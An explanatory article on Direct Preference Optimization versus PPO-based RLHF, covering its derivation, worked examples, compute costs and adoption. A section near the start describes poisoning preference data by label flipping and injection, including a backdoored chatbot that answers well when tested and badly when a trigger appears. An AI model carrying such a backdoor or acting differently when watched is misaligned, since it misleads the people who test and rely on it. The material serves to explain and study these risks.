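# Direct Preference Optimization: simplicity, stability and vulnerability to poisoned data, compared with other preference learning algorithms

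## What is preference learning, and what does it mean to poison it?

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it late in training a chatbot, after the model has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text and, usually, to imitate some example answers. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the judgements to build a scoring model, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the chatbot directly on the judgements. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler and more stable replacement for RLHF.

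Neither method has a built-in check that the judgements are honest, so a person who can tamper with the judgements can change how the finished model behaves. This tampering is called data poisoning.

### Why developers train on comparisons

Predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from following an instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from this mismatch. It is OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Text from the internet contains good and bad explanations, and a model trained on it can produce both. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

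Developers pay experts to write some good answers for the model to copy, but judging two answers is often easier than writing one. They could also ask graders to mark each answer out of ten, but this is harder than choosing the better of two, and graders who agree about which answer is better may still disagree about whether it deserves a six or an eight. Xiao and Zhu (2026) warn in their textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, that a model fitted to such marks can perform poorly because the marks are inconsistent, though they allow that marks can work where data are plentiful and careful annotation is cheap.

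Each unit of data is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" Answer A reads "About six minutes in boiling water, then a minute under the cold tap." Answer B reads "Boiling times vary, and people enjoy eggs in many different ways." A labeller picks A, so A is marked as chosen and B as rejected. The record doesn't include the labeller's reason or how clear-cut the choice was.

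The labeller need not be a person, since another language model can apply a written rubric. Nor do labellers always see two answers at a time. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs from a single ranking. (Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all into one pool, the scoring model overfitted within a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together.)

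### From comparisons to scores

Training needs some link between the quality of an answer, which nobody can observe, and the labeller's choice, which is on file. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward, a single number $r$, and that the probability of a labeller preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

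The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the six-minute answer has a reward of 2.0 and the vague one has 0.5, the gap is 1.5. Since $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, the model predicts that 82 labellers in 100 would choose the six-minute answer. A gap of zero gives an even split, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 in 100. Rewards of 102 and 100.5 would also give 82, because the scale has no natural zero and the prediction depends only on the gap.

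A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give each answer a score. Developers typically build one from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. With the scores above, the egg pair contributes a loss of 0.20. Had the label named the vague answer as the better one, the same scores would give a loss of 1.70, and training would shift the scores toward agreement with that label. The difference between the two losses is 1.5, exactly the reward gap, and this holds for any pair.

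The Bradley-Terry model makes the fairly strong assumption that all labellers share one scale. If an experienced cook wants just a number and a beginner wants a paragraph of explanation, the model treats their disagreement as chance variation around a common ranking. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the language model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader "human values".

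### PPO-based RLHF, step by step

The older procedure, PPO-based RLHF, is named after proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in its last stage. After a preparatory stage, the procedure fits a reward model and then trains the language model against it.

Before preference learning, developers prepare the model with supervised fine-tuning. Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 training prompts in the case of InstructGPT, and the model trains to imitate them. The developers then keep a frozen copy of the result, called the reference model, and later training must not move the model too far from it.

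To train the reward model, the developers next have the fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt. Labellers compare the answers, and the developers fit the reward model to the resulting pairs with the loss given above. InstructGPT used about 33,000 training prompts for this step.

In the PPO stage, no human labels anything. The language model receives a prompt, such as the egg question, and writes an answer, probably neither A nor B. The reward model scores that answer, so its scores have to be roughly right for answers that no labeller ever saw, which is difficult because it was fitted to a limited set of pairs. A value model (or critic) estimates, at each point in the answer, how much reward to expect from there on. PPO raises the probability of words that led to a better result than estimated and lowers the probability of words that led to a worse one. A clipping rule limits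 each update. Once a word's probability has moved outside a narrow band around its earlier value, for instance 0.8 to 1.2 times that value, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. The model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

Clipping restrains each single step, but many small steps can still carry the model a long way. A separate penalty restrains the total distance from the reference model. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, the objective is

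$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the average runs over prompts and the answers that the model in training writes to them. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. In practice, developers subtract $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward of each answer. Say an egg answer scores 2.0 and the model in training is four times as likely to write it as the reference model is. The logarithm of four is about 1.39. With beta at 0.1 the deduction is 0.14 and the answer keeps a net reward of 1.86; with beta at 1 the deduction is the full 1.39, which leaves 0.61. Beta therefore fixes how strongly training holds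 the model to the reference model, and a lower beta is looser.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble its training data, and because the language model might otherwise collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. For example, if the reward model scored answers with a lot of numbers too highly, training without the penalty would teach the language model to add needless numbers, such as water temperatures to two decimal places in its answer to the egg question.

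All this takes four models at once. Xiao and Zhu list them:

| Model | What it does in the PPO stage | Does it change during that stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model in training | writes the answers | yes |
| Value model | estimates the reward to come | yes |
| Reward model | scores finished answers | no |
| Reference model | supplies the baseline for the penalty | no |

For the largest InstructGPT, this meant two models of 175 billion parameters and two of 6 billion. The team kept the reward model small partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the value model as an extra burden on computation and memory, and lists newer reinforcement learning algorithms, such as GRPO, that do without it. DPO drops both the value model and the reward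 model by applying a loss directly to the preference pairs.

### What counts as poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning broadly as an adversarial attack during the training stage of a machine-learning system. PPO-based RLHF can be poisoned at several points. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* (2024), for example, adds corrupted samples to both the reward model's preference data and the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. The poison rate is the share of training pairs that the attacker has changed or added. At a rate of 1%, a dataset of 40,000 pairs contains 400 corrupted ones. Where pairs come from rankings, a labeller who reverses one ranking of nine answers corrupts 36 pairs, so about 11 reversed rankings are enough to reach that rate.

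One way poisoning attacks differ is in what the attacker can change. In a label flip, the attacker swaps the chosen and rejected labels of an existing pair, so that the vague egg answer now counts as the better one. In data injection, the attacker adds new pairs they have written themselves. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) explains that label flipping is more constrained, because the dataset stays the same size and the attacker has to work with comparisons somebody else wrote. Flipping the egg pair won't teach a model to recommend a particular brand of saucepan, because neither answer mentions one. With data injection, the attacker can write an answer that does and mark it as chosen. *Best-of-Venom* describes an injection attack that aims to make the model mention a target entity favourably or unfavourably.

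Sources use these terms differently. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) calls injection "data augmentation" and leaves label flipping to future work as a separate problem. NIST uses "label flipping" more broadly than Yang and colleagues do, since it also covers new training examples with wrong labels.

Attackers also have different goals. NIST separates availability attacks, which degrade a system on all inputs, from attacks that change its behaviour on a small set of inputs. A backdoor is of the second kind, because the unwanted behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored chatbot could answer the egg question properly whenever a tester asks it, and give useless answers only when the trigger is present. An availability attack would make its answers vaguer for every user, on eggs and on everything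 else. The word "degradation" can be slightly misleading for a language model, because a model that has learned to prefer worse answers may remain fluent.

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) build both backdoor and non-backdoor attacks by flipping preference labels. The non-backdoor attack leaves the prompt unchanged, but the backdoor attack also adds a trigger to it. The backdoor attack therefore requires the ability to edit prompts, which someone hired only to compare answers would not ordinarily have.

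Yang and colleagues model a more ambitious attacker, who has a complete target policy that specifies how probable each answer to each prompt should be. This attacker looks for the smallest set of flips that makes ordinary training end within a small tolerance of that target. A variant limits the number of flips.

An attacker must also choose which pairs to corrupt. Random poisoning picks them by chance, while selected poisoning picks the pairs that will influence training most. Pathmanathan and colleagues select pairs by training a model on the clean data, using it to rank every pair, and corrupting the top-ranked ones. The reward-model loss shows why the choice might matter. Flipping the egg pair, which has a gap of 1.5, raises the loss by 1.5, while flipping a near-tie with a gap of 0.1 raises it by only 0.1. A random attacker will use part of the poisoning budget on near-ties. However,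 selection takes more effort, because the attacker needs to see the dataset before training and have a suitable model to rank the pairs.

Preference data contains a lot of honest disagreement even before anyone poisons it. The InstructGPT labellers, who had passed a screening test and could put questions to the researchers, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and the labellers judged independently, about one label in six would go against the majority view. This is only a rough guide, because real pairs range from near-ties to obvious cases. Careless errors tend to vary in direction and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker's labels all favour the same outcome. Honest labellers can share a bias too, for example if they skim and keep choosing the longer answer, but an attacker can also choose which pairs to mislabel.

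A single pair seldom shows whether a bad label was a mistake or sabotage. If a tired labeller and a saboteur both prefer the vague egg answer, their records are identical. Alarming content is also a poor sign of poisoning. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers expect harmful prompts in this kind of data, because one purpose of the training is to penalise harmful answers to them.

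## How does DPO turn preference pairs into a training loss?

In PPO-based RLHF, preference pairs influence the language model only through the reward model. DPO uses algebra to remove this stage. For any reward, a formula gives the language model that best balances the reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues invert this formula to find the reward for which a given language model would be the best. A language model can therefore stand in for a reward model, and developers can train it directly with the reward-model loss.

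### The best model for a given reward

The derivation starts from the objective that PPO pursues, the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. Hold the reward $r$ fixed, and suppose that the model can give any probabilities at all to the possible answers. The objective then has exactly one best solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

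The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. The products no longer add up to 1, so it divides each by their sum, the normalising term $Z(x)$.

To see why no other model does better, move the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term. For a single prompt, the objective becomes

$$-\beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_r(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

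The second term doesn't depend on the model in training, so only the first matters. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore peaks when the model equals $\pi_r$.

Suppose the egg question had only two possible answers, the six-minute one with a reward of 2.0 and the vague one with a reward of 0.5. Suppose also that the reference model gave them 20% and 80% of the time. With beta at 1, multiplying each probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ gives 1.48 and 1.32, so $Z$ is their sum, 2.80, and the best model gives the six-minute answer 53% of the time. With beta at 0.1, it gives that answer practically every time.

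Nobody can calculate $Z$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write about $10^{94}$ different answers of 20 tokens. The formula alone therefore didn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. PPO moves toward the best model by trial and error, without computing $Z$.

### From the best model back to the reward

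Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This step loses no information because taking a logarithm is reversible. In the two-answer example with beta at 1, the first term is 0.97 for the six-minute answer and −0.53 for the vague one. The second term is 1.03 for both, so adding the two terms recovers the rewards of 2.0 and 0.5.

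The unknown $Z$ is still in the formula, but it depends only on the prompt, so both answers in a preference pair have the same $\beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards, and in the difference the shared term cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

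For the egg answers, 0.97 minus −0.53 is 1.5, which gives the same prediction as before, 82 labellers in 100. The cancellation works only between answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also works for rankings of more than two answers.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, dropping $Z$ doesn't restrict the rewards that DPO can learn. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best model. Of the rewards that differ only by such constants, exactly one can be written as beta times a log ratio, and DPO learns that one.

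What remains is to replace the unknown best model with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and to adjust it until it makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big]$$

The average runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. An answer's implicit reward, written in full as $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, is beta times its log ratio, which is the logarithm of its probability under the model in training minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, which is the reward-model loss with implicit rewards in place of scores. Both models can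 compute the probability of an existing answer by multiplying its token probabilities, so the model being trained never has to generate its own answers.

### One pair, worked through

Probabilities of whole answers are minute, so software stores their logarithms. An answer of 40 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a log-probability of −40. Suppose that beta is 0.1 and that training has moved one pair as follows:

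| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −42 |
| Log-probability under the model in training | −38 | −45 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × change) | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 minus −0.3, or 0.5, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or 0.474. At the start of training the model is a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and so is the margin. Each response then has a 50% chance of being the preferred one under the model, which gives a loss of 0.693.

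The chosen answer is now about 7 times as probable as it was, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable, yet a margin of 0.5 predicts only that 62 labellers in 100 would agree with the label. To predict 82 in 100, the gap between the two log-probabilities would have to grow by 15 in total, compared with only 1.5 if beta were 1. A low beta is loose in the sense that fitting the same preference data requires a much larger departure from the reference model.

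Only the gap between the two changes enters the loss, so the loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable.

### What a training step does

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the model's parameters the opposite way. For DPO it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\; \underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}\Big]$$

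The update direction raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight scales the pair's update. It equals 1 minus the probability that the model, used as a Bradley-Terry predictor, gives to the recorded label. In the worked pair, the weight is 1 − 0.622 = 0.378, down from 0.5 at the start of training. If the labels were swapped, it would be 0.622.

| Margin | Loss | Weight |
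|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the model ranks wrongly get almost full weight in the update, while pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin get almost none. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight and found that the language model could degenerate, probably because a log-probability has no lower bound. With a constant weight, training can keep lowering the rejected answer's log-probability indefinitely and damage the rest of the model, whereas the DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows.

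The weight also determines where training settles. Suppose 62 of every 100 labellers prefer one answer, 38 prefer the other, and the dataset records all their votes. At a margin of 0.5 in favour of the majority's answer, each majority label has a weight of 0.378 and each minority label a weight of 0.622. Since 62 times 0.378 is about equal to 38 times 0.622, the opposing updates cancel and the margin stops growing. A pair with only one recorded label has no opposing label to limit the margin, so its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Fisch and colleagues (2024) describe this tendency of implicit rewards to grow toward infinity.

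### When DPO and PPO-based RLHF reach the same model

The derivation implies that the two methods have the same optimal model under four conditions: labellers choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the pairs cover the answers the language model could give, the language model can represent the optimum, and training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. Practical training meets these conditions only roughly, and the consequences differ.

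When the Bradley-Terry model fails to describe people's preferences, the failure usually affects both DPO and RLHF, because reward models normally use it too. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider the Bradley-Terry assumption unreasonable for data pooled across raters. Both methods could still end up with the same model, but it would reflect average preferences that few of the raters hold.

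Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires the best model under the RLHF objective to give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They are concerned that DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, which may already favor the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −42, and training moves these to −47 and −44. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474, as in the worked pair, but the trained model is still 20 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one.

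This is a real hazard, although it isn't clear that it distinguishes DPO from RLHF. By the paper's formula for the RLHF optimum, a true reward gap of 0.5 raises the difference in log-probabilities by 5, from −8 to −3, which is the same difference that DPO reaches. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also make the rejected answer more likely here, and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. Their condition therefore seems to identify when the shared optimum agrees with the labellers, and the algebra holds without it.

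They also argue that the gradient fades before the model's ranking can reverse, which leaves training stuck. This matters more when the starting gap is larger. When the model in this example becomes indifferent between the two answers, the weight is still 0.31. If the reference model had favoured the rejected answer by 50 instead of 8, the weight at that point would be 0.007. Their remedy adds a constraint to the RLHF objective to enforce the labellers' ranking.

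#### Answers that the pairs do not cover

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers in the dataset. Two models that assign the same probabilities to those answers have the same loss, even if one of them writes nonsense the rest of the time. PPO-based RLHF computes its penalty on answers that the model has just written, so a drift toward unusual answers increases the penalty as soon as it appears. According to Swamy and colleagues, Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for this reason, direct methods such as DPO need stronger coverage than online RLHF. The condition for DPO is that no model reachable by training makes any answer more than some fixed number of times as probable as the reference model does.

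Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same set of optimal solutions, whatever the coverage. When coverage is poor, this set is large, so the methods can still arrive at different solutions.

#### Models that cannot represent the optimum

The closed-form solution assumes that a model can give answers any probabilities. A real network has a fixed number of parameters, and changing the probability of one answer changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest available approximation to the true reward, and that which approximation counts as closest depends on how often the dataset compares each pair of answers.

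In one example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter. Increasing the parameter makes answer 1 more probable and answer 2 less probable. The model starts with all three equally likely, and nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. Labellers usually prefer answer 1 there, so DPO increases the parameter, which makes answer 2, the best of the three, less likely. If the probabilities become 51%, 19% and 31%, for instance, the average reward falls from 2.0 to 1.88. PPO-based RLHF with an accurate reward model would decrease the parameter, because the reward model would give answer 2 the highest score.

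In this example, every label follows the true preferences, the data are unlimited, and the optimisation is exact. The starting model also covers all three answers equally, so good coverage doesn't guarantee the right result. DPO would succeed if most comparisons were between answers 1 and 2, so the choice of comparisons can matter as much as the accuracy of the labels. However, the example is deliberately small, with a one-parameter model that has far less freedom than a large network. The proof also assumes a large beta, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

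Gopalan and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem also affects real models. Their variant, AuxDPO, adds adjustable variables to the loss to absorb the part of the reward that the model can't represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on preference pairs built from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on held-out questions was 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO. The extra variables might help for other reasons, so the gain supports the theory only indirectly.

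Reward models have limited capacity as well, which can tip the comparison in favour of DPO. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out who wins with unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the optimum | both methods reach it | DPO reaches it; RLHF may fall short |
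| Language model cannot represent the optimum | RLHF finds the best available model; DPO may fall short | either may win; they tie if both models can express the same rewards |

The table was checked in experiments with GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. RLHF did better than DPO when half of the language model's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when only the last part of the reward model was trained. These runs used an online version of DPO, which collects new pairs from the model as it trains. In theory, collecting pairs online doesn't remove DPO's disadvantage when the language model is the weak part.

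#### Limited data

Shi and colleagues expect reward models to have an easier task than language models when data is finite, because a reward model only has to score a finished answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so its probability for the first word of the egg answer must already reflect how good the possible continuations are. Even if the rule for good answers is simple, the probabilities needed to produce them may be complicated.

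The proof of a gap between reward models and DPO uses a specially built task with two-token answers, in which an answer has $d$ features that labellers could respond to but they care about only $k$ of them. With $n$ preference pairs, a reward model's error can shrink to the order of $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error stays at the order of $d / n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. Reaching the smaller error requires an estimator that explicitly searches for a few relevant features, which takes a lot of computation and isn't how developers ordinarily train reward models. The proof therefore shows that a gap is possible, but is weaker evidence of how large it is. In tests on GPT-2 Large with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models did learn the preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards when data were scarce.

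The gap disappears in a simpler setting that many proofs use. In a log-linear policy, the probability of each answer depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Shi and colleagues note that if such a policy scores each answer as a whole, DPO and reward learning estimate the same weights and need the same amount of data. Results proved for log-linear policies therefore may not reflect how the methods differ in models that write token by token.

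#### Training that stops early

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, while PPO trains on answers that change as the model does. Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so the two methods can produce different models even where their optimum is the same.

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward model and the language model can express the same rewards, the optimum is attainable, and optimisation is exact. To test how well this equivalence holds in practice, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting checkpoint, preference data, settings and even the DPO loss for both methods. The DPO side trained on the original pairs. On the RLHF side, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model fitted to the original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o, acting as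 judge, clearly preferred the summaries from the RLHF side, and a second pass over the original pairs did not eliminate the difference.

This result is puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the pairs it was trained on. Swamy and colleagues examined several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online procedure barely helped, so the quantity of generated data was probably not the cause. Both methods had the same kind of penalty for leaving the reference model, so a difference in the penalty couldn't explain everything. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, though they don't claim to have ruled out the alternatives. On this account, a reward model learns the simple rule from the pairs, and the second stage then only has to search among language models that are good by some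 simple rule. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries nearly as well as one of equal size.

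## Why did so many developers adopt DPO, and where is it used now?

The second training stage, which gave Swamy and colleagues better summaries, also makes PPO-based RLHF resource-intensive. DPO leaves this stage out, and published comparisons estimate that PPO needs roughly ten times the resources of training on a fixed dataset. Many developers of open models chose DPO, the less demanding option, in 2023 and 2024. Some recent models still go through a DPO stage, often followed by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Others skip DPO and go straight to reinforcement learning.

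### What DPO leaves out

Most of the saving comes from not generating text, because DPO only reads answers that are already in the dataset. A language model can read a finished answer in a single pass, but writing one takes a separate pass for each token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on a 13-billion-parameter model and found that writing answers took up more than 95% of PPO's training time.

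DPO also needs less memory than PPO because it keeps two models loaded instead of four. *An Empathetic User-Centric Chatbot for Emotional Support* (2023) gives this as a reason for choosing DPO.

Developers can even remove the frozen reference model from memory before DPO training starts. The DPO loss needs the reference model's log-probability for each answer, and the answers never change, so developers can compute these numbers once and store them. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes using this shortcut to train Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. A second copy of the 70-billion-parameter version would occupy 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. The team instead stored about 669,000 numbers, one for each answer in 334,302 preference pairs. They saved more memory by running the chosen and rejected answers through the model separately, and in a test the two changes left the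 training loss nearly identical. PPO can't compute the log-probabilities before training because its reference model has to score answers that the model writes during training.

DPO uses an ordinary supervised training loop, which reads a batch of preference pairs, computes the loss and updates the model. Rafailov and colleagues print code for the loss in an appendix. PPO involves many more decisions, such as whether to start the value model from the reward model and how to rescale the rewards. Ivison and colleagues compared their PPO code with four other open implementations on eight such choices, and no two of the five matched on all eight.

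DPO adds only one setting, beta, to those of supervised training, but poorly chosen settings can still hurt results. In tests on an early version of Tülu 3, ordinary DPO with beta at 0.1 averaged 55.2 across benchmarks, slightly below the 55.7 of the model it started from. The team adopted a variant that divides each answer's log ratio by the answer's length. This variant scored between 46.8 and 57.3 across the settings the team tried, which differed in beta, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. At one combination of beta and learning rate, cutting three passes to one raised the score from 53.4 to 57.3.

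### What the savings amount to

The Tülu 3 team and Ivison and colleagues each compared the speed of PPO and DPO. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compared the speed of PPO with that of other methods that, like DPO, train on a fixed dataset.

| Comparison | PPO | Training on a fixed dataset | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | 28 hours on two nodes | DPO: 4 hours on one node | 14 |
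| Ivison and colleagues | 3 days | DPO: 9 hours | 8 |
| *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* | 730 GPU-hours | other methods: 65 GPU-hours | 11 |

The ratios are rough. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on a 256-size pod of TPUs, Google's AI chips, but they used pods of two sizes and don't specify which they used for DPO. If they used the smaller one, the ratio in computing would be 16. Training their reward model took about another 10 hours. The 730 GPU-hours come from a PPO system that its developers say was not fully optimised.

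Better engineering can close much of the gap in training time. When Ivison and colleagues had the model answer 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, PPO's training time fell from 60 hours to 12, compared with nine for DPO, and its average benchmark score fell only from 61.7 to 61.1. Developers using PPO still have to train the reward model first. The team kept the slow version for their other experiments because the fast one gave no better results.

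*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) lists PPO runs that finished sooner than DPO runs. In one example, PPO took 106 minutes on an A100 GPU and DPO took 150 minutes on a slower A40, so the times don't show which method needs more computation.

DPO takes about as much compute as the supervised fine-tuning that comes before it. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), DPO took 49 GPU-hours on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and supervised fine-tuning took 30. On Pythia 2.8B, a smaller model, DPO took 48 and supervised fine-tuning took 52. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the final DPO run took 80 GPU-hours and supervised fine-tuning took 192. A team with enough compute for supervised fine-tuning therefore usually has enough for DPO too.

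Small teams can also run DPO on modest hardware. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) compares DPO with other methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with each run on one GPU with 40 GB of memory. DPO no longer has the lowest hardware requirements, since the method proposed in that paper ran on a 24 GB GPU.

Comparing the price of single runs understates DPO's savings, because developers train many trial versions. The Tülu 3 team tested more than a dozen mixtures of preference data. With PPO, each mixture would have needed its own reward model and a slower training run. The team thought that more tuning might well have improved their PPO results, but they used DPO for most of their preference experiments, mainly because they judged it more economical. They did not claim that DPO produces better models in general.

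### How DPO spread

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. By the end of 2023, developers had used it for Zephyr, a chatbot from the company Hugging Face, and for Tülu 2, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Ivison and colleagues name both, along with Mixtral-Instruct from the French company Mistral, as strong models trained with DPO. They say DPO is popular in the open-source community because it is easy to implement and use. In 2024, developers also used it for StableLM 2 and Meta's much larger Llama 3.

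DPO's low training cost mattered more because, by 2024, developers could download preference data instead of hiring their own labellers as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on each of 14 public datasets. These included 500,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 158,530 pairs labelled by people in HH-RLHF, and 60,908 pairs in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rather than people judged answers written by other models. UltraFeedback improved the model's average score the most, from 56.8 to 61.0, while HH-RLHF raised it to 58.1.

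The Tülu 3 team built most of their own pairs in a similar way. For each prompt, they took answers from four models, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and they picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. They also tried five language models as judges, and the resulting DPO models had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. The lowest score came from using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, which anyone can download, so a developer without access to the best judge would have lost less than a point.

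Working code was public as well. The Tülu 3 team describe the version in TRL, an open library, as a canonical implementation of DPO, and Ivison and colleagues released their own training code. Developers also reused each other's settings. Ivison and colleagues tried three values of beta and three learning rates, then chose the values that Zephyr's developers had suggested and Tülu 2 had already used. A newcomer in 2024 could copy nearly the whole procedure, which was much harder with PPO.

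### DPO in 2025 and 2026

Developers of open models have since returned to reinforcement learning, this time to train models on prompts whose answers a program can check rather than on preferences. After the DPO stage, the Tülu 3 team used PPO to train their model on about 30,000 such prompts in mathematics and instruction following. A correct answer earned a reward of 10 and any other answer earned nothing. This method needs no reward model to score the answers, but generating them still takes compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, describes the same order as usual: supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning by RLHF or DPO, then reinforcement learning.

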